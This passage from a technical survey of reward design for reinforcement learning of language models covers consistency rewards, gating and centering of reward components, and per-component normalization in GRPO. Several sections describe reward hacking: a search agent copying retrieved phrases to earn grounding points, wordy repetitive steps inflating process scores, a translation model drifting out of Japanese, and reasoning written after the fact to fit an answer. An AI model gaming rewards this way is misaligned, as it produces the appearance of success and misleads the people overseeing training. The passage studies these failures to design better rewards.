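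|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the penalty | 55.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Reference model writes its own answer from the reasoning | 55.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

GRPO-CARE raised consistency by 24.5 points, 12.1 of which came from removing the penalty. Removing the penalty also accounts for 4.6 of the 6.7 points gained on the hardest questions. The version in the third row rewarded reasoning from which the reference model could generate the right answer. It had the highest consistency but was less accurate than training with no consistency reward and no penalty.

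A simpler check suits tasks with yes-or-no answers. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic that reads a computer-using agent's next action, gives a reason and judges whether the action is correct. A program counts approving words in the reason, such as "valid", and disapproving ones, such as "incorrect". The larger count determines whether the reason is classed as favorable or unfavorable, and a second language model decides ties. The critic earns 0.05 if its reason agrees with its verdict and 0.9 if the verdict is right.

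Consistency rose from 90.5% to 99.6%, while accuracy fell from 66.1% to 65.3%, a difference of six answers on a test of 738. However, Wu and colleagues measured consistency with the same formula they used as the reward. Some of the rise could therefore come from the critic learning to use words on the lists.

### Does the answer survive a shuffle?

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ACRE, a method that tests a model's reasoning by keeping it fixed, shuffling the multiple-choice options and having the model answer again. If the reasoning shows that someone will turn off the tap next, the model should choose that option wherever it appears in the list.

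The consistency reward depends on both answers. The last column adds 1 for a correct first answer and leaves out smaller rewards for format and length.

| First answer | Answer after the shuffle | Consistency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

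The 0.9 in the third row is for sound reasoning that ends in a wrong choice. On the video benchmark MMVU, 18.4% of outputs from Video-R1-7B, an earlier model, combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer, and only 2.5% combined flawed reasoning with a right one. An outcome reward discourages the correct reasoning in that 18.4%. But the second answer can also be right by luck, and ACRE still gives 0.9.

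In the fourth row, a consistent mistake is rewarded. If only one of four wrong rollouts in a group repeated its mistake after the shuffle, it would get an advantage of +1.73. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on MMVU was 65.6% with this reward set to 0.3, 64.3% without it, and 62.9% with it set to 0.5. They suggest that a small reward stabilizes learning, though a difference of 1.3 points is weak evidence of that.

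They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitation.

| Measure | Imitation only | GRPO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning matches answer, MathVista | 85.2% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Reasoning matches answer, MMVU | 82.3% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Answer survives shuffle, MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% | 74.6% |
| Answer survives shuffle, VideoMME | 12.5% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Answer survives shuffle, TempCompass | 5.9% | 10.4% | 17.3% |
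| Average accuracy, three video benchmarks | 61.1% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| Average accuracy, two mathematics benchmarks | 56.8% | 58.3% | 59.8% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, outcome-only training made the reasoning match the answer less often than before training, while ACRE made it match more often. Human experts found the same pattern on MathVista, but they checked only 50 outputs per model, of which 44 were consistent before training, 41 after outcome-only training and 45 with ACRE.

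On the shuffle test, by contrast, outcome-only training improved the results. Huang and colleagues attribute the low starting rates to the imitation-trained model's tendency to end its reasoning with a letter, as in "thus the answer is (C)". After a shuffle, that letter belongs to another option. A model can therefore do better on this test by naming the option's content instead of its letter, even if its reasoning is no better. The gains in accuracy suggest that ACRE changed more than this tendency, but they are only about two points.

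### Does rewording the question change the answer?

ACRE keeps the reasoning fixed, while other methods have the model answer each of several versions of a question from scratch. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses a language model to write paraphrases that must all have the same answer. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) scores pairs of answers, one to a spatial question and one to an altered version of it, then converts the pair scores into a reward for each answer.

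*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) combines the accuracy reward with a reward for consistent answers to logically equivalent questions. Answers that are both wrong and inconsistent rank lowest, so, as in ACRE, a wrong answer ranks higher if it is consistent.

Such a reward may also have no measurable effect. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded a 9-billion-parameter model for giving the same yes-or-no answer to different presentations of a logic problem. In one version, GRPO's normalization canceled the consistency component. A second version put the answers to all presentations of a problem into one group, but the effect on consistency was still within the variation between random seeds, which was 1.3 to 2.8 points.

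### Do separate rollouts reason alike?

In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied 126 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved at least five times each. For each problem, they compared the correct rollout most like the others with the one least like them. A blind review found unresolved errors or missing support in 22% of the most typical rollouts and 35% of the least typical.

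Their reward, RoAR, therefore favors correct rollouts that resemble the rest of the group:

$$r_i = c_i \cdot \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s(i,j)$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $K$ is the number of rollouts, and $s(i,j)$ is the similarity between two pieces of reasoning, based half on meaning and half on shared words. The comparison includes rollouts with wrong answers, but they get no reward for agreement. A right answer gets 2 points, plus up to about 1 more for agreement.

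In the main experiment, RoAR raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.5% to 55.5%. That gain of 6.0 points came from one random seed, and the other two gave +0.1 and −0.9. The average over all three was +1.7 points. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the three runs gave −1.1, +2.8 and +2.6, averaging +1.4. RoAR probably helps a little, but three runs per model leave considerable doubt.

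RoAR's reasoning also seemed sounder than GRPO's. On 100 problems that every model solved, human review found unsound reasoning in 18% of RoAR's solutions and 32% of GRPO's. When GPT-6.1 Sol applied the same guidelines, the rates were 35% and 42%. Son and colleagues also trained a model with GRPO-CARE, and human review found unsound reasoning in 27% of its solutions. Its accuracy was 50.1%, only 0.6 points above GRPO's, so GRPO-CARE's larger gains on video questions did not carry over to this test.

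Son and colleagues tested whether rewarding similar reasoning makes a model settle on one answer. They sampled four solutions per problem and counted how often at least three had the same final answer. This happened on 48.8% of problems with RoAR and 48.7% with GRPO. On the remaining problems, where the answers varied more, RoAR was right 28.1% of the time and GRPO 21.2%. These results are evidence that RoAR's accuracy gain did not come from converging on one answer.

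The second comparison is weaker evidence than the first. It averages five benchmarks equally, and most of the gain comes from the two smallest, which have 30 and 40 problems. On OlympiadBench, with 675 problems, the gain was only 2.0 points. Both this check and the review of reasoning used the models from the seed with the 6.0-point gain. The check also compares only final answers, so the model could still have come to use fewer methods for each problem.

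### Does the model reason in the user's language?

Language consistency matters when users need to read the reasoning. The best-known early example of a reward for it is DeepSeek-R1's in 2025, which discouraged mixing languages. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports that the reward kept the reasoning in the prompt's language but slightly reduced reasoning performance.

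Accuracy can fall much more when developers change the language by prompting. *LANG* (2026) reports that one prompting method raised Qwen2.5-3B's language consistency on a mathematics benchmark from 23.3% to 85.1% but reduced its accuracy by 11.3%. Training without a language constraint tended to improve accuracy and reduce language consistency.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek. Before this training, the model did not reason in Greek on any of 5,156 Greek questions. After they trained it to imitate Greek reasoning, it did so on 98%. They then applied reinforcement learning with and without a language reward, and included a control run with random rewards.

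| Stage or reward | Reasons in Greek | Accuracy | Omits the requested answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 98.0% | 73.7% | 24.1% |
| Random reward | 98.1% | 74.0% | 22.1% |
| Correctness, format and finishing within the limit | 98.2% | 77.2% | 2.5% |
| The same, plus language | 98.0% | 77.2% | 5.6% |

The language reward did not change the model's language or accuracy, because imitation had already taught it to reason in Greek and the other rewards did not undo that. A language reward may still help when training shifts a model away from the user's language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos cite earlier work on a small model in which an accuracy-only reward reduced language consistency to zero, and a language reward restored it without lowering accuracy.

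The effect of a consistency reward also depends on what exactly it checks. According to *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026), the medical system CURE-Med gives language consistency a weight of 0.30 but checks only the final answer, so a model can reason in English and still earn the full reward. The Greek study measures the share of Greek letters in the reasoning itself. In tests before training, a draft of this reward gave full marks to fluent Greek text with no calculations. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then required the reasoning to contain at least one intermediate value other than the answer.

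### Consistent, true and faithful

Reasoning can be consistent across rollouts and still be false. In one problem from Son and colleagues, a country demands three bushels of barley at the world price and produces one, so it has to import two. Two rollouts gave the correct price, but one wrongly described the two bushels as exports. Its agreement score was 0.788, while the rollout that correctly described them as imports scored 0.671. If many rollouts make the same mistake, a reward for agreement favors it.

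Reasoning can also be true and consistent with the answer but unfaithful, meaning that it did not produce the answer. A model might choose "hit ball with club" before it reasons and then write that the ball is on the tee. GRPO-CARE's reference model would assign the answer a high probability given that reasoning, so the rollout could earn the bonus. The reference model also receives the question and may be able to answer it without the reasoning, but GRPO-CARE never measures the answer's probability in that case.

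A high likelihood doesn't show a logical connection either. The guess based on the film's country could earn the bonus too, because "*Marty* is an American film" makes "United States" a likely answer.

The designs offer more protection against consistent mistakes than against reasoning written to fit an answer.

| Design | Protection against consistent mistakes | Protection against reasoning written to fit |
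|---|---|---|
| GRPO-CARE | Wrong answers get no bonus | None if the justification makes the answer likely |
| OS-Oracle | Accuracy has 18 times the weight of consistency | None, because the reason only has to match the verdict |
| ACRE | A repeated mistake earns less than a right answer, but more than two different mistakes | Exposes reasoning that depends on an option's letter, but not a justification that names its content |
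| RoAR | Wrong answers get no bonus, but flawed reasoning with a right answer can | None if other rollouts contain similar justifications |
| Greek language reward | A separate reward for correctness | Requires an intermediate value, which the model could add afterward |

As with cited evidence, a researcher can test faithfulness by changing the reasoning and checking the answer. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning short, whereas *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) replaced it with reasoning from another language. With low-resource languages included, the answer stayed the same after this replacement about 71% of the time for Indo-European languages and 55% for others. An unchanged answer could mean that the model ignored the new reasoning or that it followed the new reasoning to the same conclusion. Inserting reasoning that leads to a different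 answer would separate these two explanations.

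## How should the components be combined so that correctness comes first?

Grounding and consistency scores can rise while the answer stays wrong, so a designer who rewards them has to decide how much a wrong answer may earn. There are four common rules:

- A weighted sum adds up all the components, whether or not the answer is right.
- Gating counts the other components only when the answer is right.
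- Centering uses them to rank wrong answers against one another, without giving wrong answers a bonus on average.
- Filtering uses them to choose which rollouts enter the update, and the outcome reward alone then sets the advantages.

### What EvidenceRL's weights put first

In EvidenceRL, Tamo and colleagues add up rewards for format (1 point), correctness (up to 1) and grounding (up to 2). A wrong answer that its evidence fully supports therefore gets 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, while a right answer that its evidence contradicts gets 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. In general, a wrong answer outranks a right one when its grounding score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is more than 1 higher.

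The table applies each rule to the same four hypothetical answers to a bar examination question. For centering, the grounding score ranges from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 1. The filter keeps one right answer and one wrong answer.

| Answer | EvidenceRL's total | Advantage, sum | Advantage, gating | Advantage, centering | Advantage, filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, supported | 4 | +1.34 | +1.63 | +2.00 | +1 |
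| Wrong, supported | 3 | +0.45 | −0.82 | −0.50 | Left out |
| Right, contradicted | 2 | −0.45 | 0 | +1.00 | Left out |
| Wrong, contradicted | 1 | −1.34 | −0.82 | −1.50 | −1 |

Only the sum makes a wrong answer more likely and a right one less likely.

On the cardiac task, correctness counts for even less than its weight suggests. The correctness score is the share of the model's five diagnoses that match the patient's record, so one more correct diagnosis should add 0.2 points. But the program that checks for matches during training is strict about wording, and it recognized only 58% of the diagnoses that a judge accepted as correct. One more correct diagnosis therefore added about 0.12 points on average, the same as a rise of 0.12 in the grounding score. Even so, adding grounding to the reward lowered F1 by only a few points. A sum that could favor wrong answers does limited damage if well-supported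 answers are usually correct.

A designer might want a wrong diagnosis with accurate support to score higher than a right one with contradicted reasoning. If a doctor reviews every answer, the wrong diagnosis is easy to trace and correct, whereas the right one may be a lucky guess. Tamo and colleagues also took their reference answers from hospital diagnosis codes, which can be incomplete, so some well-supported answers marked wrong may be right. This order is a poor choice when people act on answers without checking them, and Tamo and colleagues warn that well-cited reasoning can look authoritative when its conclusion is wrong.

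### A search agent that collected the easy points

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a sum that went wrong. The book, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, covers a series of training runs on one or a few GPUs. One of them trained a search agent with 4 billion parameters on the reward

$$R = F_1 + w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a M$$

where $F_1$ measures word overlap with the reference answer and $G$ measures how much of the answer appears in the retrieved passages. The other three terms are penalties for the number of tool calls ($C$), repeated searches ($D$) and malformed calls ($M$).

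At step 500, the agent averaged about 26.8% exact matches on held-out questions. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding to about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Around step 1,302, its outputs reached the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma says the agent learned to search a lot, but the log for step 1,000 lists about one query per question. One query fits the reward better, because an agent that searches once and copies a phrase from the results avoids most of the penalties and earns the grounding points, even if the phrase is wrong.

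If correctness outweighs all the other components combined, every fully correct answer outranks every wrong one. Verma's claim that different weights would only have moved the problem, because the agent could always have earned reward from some mix of easy components, is therefore too strong as a claim about ranking. But an experiment in *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ranking answers correctly isn't enough.

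Ye and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems using a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. In one version, they added 0.8 times the average step score to the outcome reward. If step scores run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, this bonus is too small to give a wrong answer a higher total reward than a right one. All three models they trained were still less accurate than with the outcome reward alone. Solutions became much longer and nearly stopped varying, and they conclude that the policy had learned to raise its average score with wordy, repetitive steps.

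The way GRPO computes advantages probably contributed. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, a bonus too small to rank a wrong answer above a right one matters less. When the answers are all right or all wrong, the rollouts differ only in their step scores, and GRPO scales up those differences until the advantages are as large as in a mixed group. The weight of 0.8 came from earlier work, so a smaller one might have done less harm.

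### Paying for good behavior only when the answer is right

Verma replaced the sum with a gate:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\bigl(w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a M\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The factor in front of the bracket is 0 when $F_1$ is 0, so a completely wrong answer now gets no reward for grounding. The factor rises to about 0.31 when $F_1$ is 0.5 and 0.73 when it is 1.

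This gradual gate helps because a grounded answer that is half right scores higher than an ungrounded one, whereas a strict on-off switch would treat both as failures. Verma prefers the gradual gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that isn't an advantage in GRPO, which never differentiates the reward.

The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so an agent that is going to fail anyway can repeat a search twenty times without being penalized. For web agents, Verma recommends gating only some components. Rewards and penalties for valid tool calls, safety and repeated actions always apply. The agent gets credit for progress only if a program confirms that something has changed, for example that a form contains the right values. Bonuses for efficiency and similar qualities apply only after success or confirmed progress.

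The earlier run's collapse is weaker evidence for the gate than it appears. The plain sum alone doesn't explain it, because a later run with the plain sum didn't collapse, though it did worse than the gated version. The extra components seem to have been useful, since a run with only the $F_1$ reward collapsed at around step 600 after the agent began making needless tool calls.

Verma can't reliably measure the gate's benefit. Two evaluations of the best version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't found out why they differ. The difference is larger than the drop in accuracy that exposed the original problem.

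### Making quality a condition for correctness

A gate can also work in the other direction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, trained models to solve mathematics problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, and to reason in the same language. Their reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right and all quality conditions hold} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the answer is wrong and all quality conditions hold} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

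The three conditions are that the output has the required format, the reasoning and answer are in the user's language, and the text doesn't get stuck repeating itself. A program checks all three. For example, it counts any repeated sequence of 20 tokens as a failure.

Under this rule, correctness comes first only among outputs that meet the conditions. A right answer with English reasoning earns 0, less than a wrong answer with Korean reasoning. The rule makes sense if users can't use an output that breaks a condition and a program can check the condition reliably. It would be risky for grounding, because a classifier that wrongly found a contradiction would cancel the whole reward for a right answer.

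The closest baseline, SoftLC-RL, is a sum that gives 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for using the user's language. The table shows the share of answers that were both right and in the user's language, averaged over the five languages.

| Model | Sum | R3S |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.5% | 63.7% |

With the summed reward, the smallest model got 38.9% of the Korean problems right, but never while reasoning in Korean. With R3S, it got 26.2% right and reasoned in Korean. If training accuracy was similar, the sum would have given an average reward of 0.389 for reasoning in another language and 0.262 + 0.1 = 0.362 for reasoning in Korean, so the language bonus would have been too small to make up for the lower accuracy. For both Qwen3 models, though, the same bonus kept 99.9% of outputs in the right language.

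R3S's gains can't all be credited to the gate, because the method also trains the model to translate problems and gives it hints. Liu and colleagues tested those additions but did not test removing only the gate. On Qwen3-1.7B, a version with translation training but without hints or the filtering of translation tasks reached 44.1%. The hints and filtering therefore account for 3.3 points of the 10.7-point gain, and the gate accounts for an unknown share of the remaining 7.4.

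### Ranking wrong answers against one another

A strict correctness gate gives the same reward to a solution with one arithmetic slip and to complete nonsense. PROGRS, a method from Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the difference between them. It computes the usual advantage from the outcome reward and then adds a process score:

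$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \tilde S_i, \qquad \tilde S_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \bar S_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

$S_i$ is the process score of rollout $i$, $\bar S_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average process score of the wrong answers in its group, and $\lambda$ is a weight. A process reward model estimates after each step how likely that step is to be correct. The process score is the average of these estimates, minus a deduction where they fluctuate sharply.

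In one problem, the model had to find the largest value of a fraction with four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4, when the right answer was $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, or about 0.81. The argument was orderly, and its process score was 0.736. Process scores for the wrong answers in the group averaged 0.643, so centering reduced the bonus to 0.093.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with eight rollouts per problem and compared three rewards.

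| Test | Outcome only | Process scores added without centering | PROGRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.4% | 67.8% | 74.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.3% | 30.8% | 35.1% |
| Minerva Math | 14.6% | 20.2% | 22.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 48.8% | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 8.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.3% | 8.3% | 10.7% |

Simply adding the process scores helped on three tests and hurt on three. Centering improved five of the six results and left the other unchanged. The two AIME tests have only 30 problems each, so the differences on them amount to about one problem.

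In PROGRS, Rezaei Ravari and colleagues center only the wrong answers, which lowers their advantages relative to right answers and so pushes the policy toward correctness. They argue that centering leaves the average update unchanged and only makes it less noisy, which would be true if they subtracted the same number from every rollout. Their own results fit the first explanation. With four rollouts per problem, subtracting the group's average from right and wrong answers alike gave 63.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS.

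Centering does not guarantee that every wrong answer gets a negative advantage. If only one of eight answers is right, each wrong answer starts with an advantage of −0.38, and a weighted bonus above 0.38 would make it positive. The benefit was less consistent for a 7-billion-parameter model, with PROGRS doing best on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench but an outcome-only baseline doing better on the other three tests.

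### Choosing which rollouts to learn from

Ye and colleagues keep process scores out of the reward altogether. Their method, PROF, generates more rollouts than it needs and gives each a consistency score:

$$c_i = (\bar s_i - \text{penalty}_i)\cdot r_i$$

Here $\bar s_i$ is the average step score, $r_i$ is 1 for a right solution and −1 for a wrong one, and the penalty applies to solutions with only one step or too many. Suppose PROF samples 16 solutions, of which 10 are right, and keeps eight. It keeps the four right solutions with the highest-scoring steps and four wrong ones, which it picks at random or, in a second version, by taking those with the lowest-scoring steps. GRPO then trains the model on these eight using only the outcome reward.

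The second version leaves out right answers with poor reasoning and wrong answers with good reasoning, so training neither reinforces nor discourages them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Outcome only | Sum | PROF, wrong answers kept at random | PROF, both groups ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
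| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Summing the rewards gave the worst result in every row of the table. Ranking both the right and the wrong answers also hurt the Llama model slightly, perhaps because the process reward model was trained on solutions from Qwen models. Ye and colleagues suggest ranking only the right answers when the step scores are less reliable.

The filter is far from precise. Before training, Claude judged that 26.3% of the 7B model's correct answers had flawed reasoning. Dropping the lowest-scoring half removed 65.9% of these flawed solutions, whereas dropping half at random would have removed about 50%, so about 18% of the remaining correct answers were still flawed. After training, Claude found flawed reasoning in 6% of correct answers with PROF and 8% with outcome-only GRPO.

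Filters need to rank right and wrong answers separately. When Ye and colleagues ranked them together, the filter removed too many wrong answers, and this version performed worst of those they compared. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues tested a filter that discarded solutions with unsteady step scores. This method scored 63.0% on MATH-500, 11 points below PROGRS with the same number of rollouts.

PROF uses more compute per update because it generates and scores solutions that it then discards. It still outperformed GRPO in a comparison on the 7B model with equal compute.

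### When no answer is right

Suppose all four answers to the bar examination question are wrong, and the evidence supports one and contradicts the other three.

| Rule | Advantage of the supported answer | Advantage of each contradicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Gating | 0 | 0 |
| Centering | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Filtering | 0 | 0 |

When a group contains no right answer, gating and filtering provide no learning signal, like an outcome reward. Centering still reinforces the supported wrong answer, though less strongly than the sum does, so it protects against rewarding errors mainly in groups that contain a right answer.

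A gate can therefore stop an agent that rarely succeeds from learning. Verma recommends first training such an agent by imitation, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks. Liu and colleagues addressed problems that their model could solve in English but not in the user's language. When all the answers in a group were wrong, they added the first 200 or so tokens of a correct English solution to the prompt and sampled again. This produced at least one right answer in about 70% to 80% of cases. Training with these hints raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 44.1% to 46.5% on test prompts that contained no hints. R3S discards a group if the hints fail too, so the model never learns only from the 0.1 points given for acceptable wrong answers.

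The alternative is to give near misses partial reward, as E-GRPO does. The strongest result for this approach comes from a very small model. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics problems with a weighted sum of two scores: the share of the model's steps that matched the reference calculations, and whether the final answer was right.

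| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

Rewarding only the steps beat rewarding only the answer by 10 points. The two scores were in little conflict, because the last calculation in these problems usually gives the answer. However, the steps-only model's explanations were worse. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-only model and 60% for the model with a 0.9 weight on steps.

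These results are compatible with the evidence for gating, because the components measured different things. Palandye and colleagues compared each step with a known correct calculation, and E-GRPO rewarded entities from the question's known solution, so both gave credit for progress toward the right answer. In Verma's sum, by contrast, an agent could earn grounding points for copying a wrong answer from a page. CaRR's citation score had the same weakness, and accuracy fell below that of plain GRPO when wrong answers could earn it.

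Rewarding near misses is therefore safest when a program can check progress against a known solution and the policy rarely succeeds without help. Gating suits components that a wrong answer can satisfy as well as a right one, provided the policy already succeeds some of the time. Because an agent can move from the first situation to the second during training, Verma recommends a gate that is gradual at first and becomes strict once the agent has begun to succeed.

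## Why do the weights a designer sets often fail to set priorities?

A gate decides when a component counts, and its weight is supposed to decide how much. In GRPO, however, a component affects the update only through the differences it makes between rollouts in the same group. The advantage for a weighted sum can be written component by component:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} \frac{w_k\,(r_{ik}-\bar r_k)}{\sigma_R}$$

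Here $r_{ik}$ is rollout $i$'s score on component $k$, $\bar r_k$ is the group's average score on that component, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the total rewards. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores on component $k$, the component's typical contribution is $w_k\sigma_k/\sigma_R$. The designer sets $w_k$, but the effective weight is $w_k\sigma_k$. When all rollouts in the group score the same on a component, $\sigma_k$ is 0 and the component has no influence.

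### When only the format varies

Suppose correctness has a weight of 10 and correct formatting a weight of 0.1. All four answers in a group are wrong, and one is also badly formatted.

| Rollout | Correctness | Format | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 |

A second group with three right answers and one wrong one, all well formatted, would get the same advantages as the first. The update therefore reinforces format in the first group as strongly as correctness in the second, although the weights differ by a factor of 100. Cutting the format weight to 0.01 would change almost nothing, because $\sigma_R$ would shrink by the same factor.

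The ratio of the weights matters only in groups where both components vary. If one answer in a group of four is right but badly formatted and the other three are wrong but well formatted, the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73, as the designer intended. But if an agent succeeds in only 5% of its attempts, about 81% of groups of four contain no right answer. When format varies within one of those groups, the reward-driven update depends entirely on format.

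By the same arithmetic, a component gives no protection while every rollout satisfies it. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), for example, trained small models to answer questions in languages such as Thai and Korean from English sources. Its reward gave a weight of 0.5 to answering in the user's language and 1 each to word overlap and a judge's score. With this reward alone, language consistency could still fall by up to about 27 percentage points, to below the untrained model's level. A plausible reason is that the language component varied little until some answers had already drifted into English.

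Changing the weights can also make little difference to the finished model. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which trains a model to write reports on rare diseases, compared four sets of weights for the same six components, and the average scores ranged only from 70.65 to 71.68. Removing one component, the reward for finding the right source article, lowered the average to 69.83. Weights mattered more in CaRR, where performance peaked sharply at a rubric weight of 0.3.

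### The component with the widest spread

When several components vary, the one with the widest spread has the most influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved this for large groups in *MO-GRPO*. If the components are uncorrelated, the correlation between one component and the advantage equals that component's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. With two equally weighted components whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98.

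MO-GRPO normalizes each reward component within the group before adding them up. Two uncorrelated components then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. Multiplying one component's scores by 100 no longer changes the advantage, because the normalization removes the factor.

The MO-GRPO paper first compares the method with GRPO on a simulated choice among 50 options, each with a hidden value. Each of three rewards was that value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it. MO-GRPO improved on all three rewards, while GRPO learned slowly or failed to learn from the two less noisy ones because the noisiest reward dominated the advantage. The goals did not conflict, since all three rewards ranked the options in the same order on average.

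The goals did conflict in a translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, who asked three small models to translate English texts into easily readable Japanese. They rewarded accuracy, measured by a model called BLEURT, and readability, measured by a formula for Japanese. Across the test texts, the standard deviation of the readability scores was two to three times that of the accuracy scores. Each cell gives accuracy, readability and, for trained models, how often GPT-4o-mini preferred their translations to the untrained model's.

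| Model | Untrained | GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.90 / 35.6% | 0.66 / 0.69 / 68.8% |
| Sarashina2.2-3B | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.86 / 66.0% | 0.69 / 0.76 / 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.65 / 0.74 / 53.0% | 0.67 / 0.67 / 88.8% |

GRPO raised readability scores but lowered accuracy in all three models. The Llama model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it rephrased the source in English, which scored 0.99 for readability. The preference figures support MO-GRPO, but Qwen's figure of 88.8% is hard to explain from the two rewards, which barely changed.

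Skipping the division by $\sigma_R$ did not solve the problem, because it changes the size of a group's advantages but not how much each component contributes relative to the others. The Llama model trained this way still lost accuracy, with scores of 0.63 and 0.77.

Fixing the readability reward worked almost as well as MO-GRPO. In a similar experiment with Chinese, GRPO raised the Llama model's share of non-Chinese outputs from 14.7% to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for non-Chinese text. The share fell to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the two trained models to the untrained one at similar rates, 71.5% and 74.0%. Much of the problem had come from a readability score that rewarded text in the wrong language.

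Giving components equal influence can also keep training from improving any of them. In a test on general instructions, one reward model favored long answers, while a second component rewarded answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the Qwen model's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both near their starting values, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when both goals matter equally, but a designer who cared more about quality would have gained nothing.

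### Normalizing each component first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same normalization and add a further step. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization computes advantages as follows:

1. For each component, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each normalized score by its weight and add them up.
3. Subtract the average of these sums over the whole batch, which contains many groups, and divide by their standard deviation.

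The first two steps give

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The third keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds components. Without it, some training runs failed to converge.

Because the method applies the weights after the first normalization, they also take effect when only one component varies. In the group of four wrong answers, the format weight of 0.1 gives sums of +0.06 and −0.17. In a group where only correctness varies, the weight of 10 makes the sums 100 times larger. They stay 100 times larger after the third step, which divides the sums in both groups by the same number.

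Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO discards information about how many reward components a rollout satisfies. In a group of two rollouts scored on two equally weighted pass-or-fail components, total rewards of 0 and 1 mean that the second rollout satisfies one component, while totals of 0 and 2 mean that it satisfies both.

| Total rewards | GRPO advantages | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
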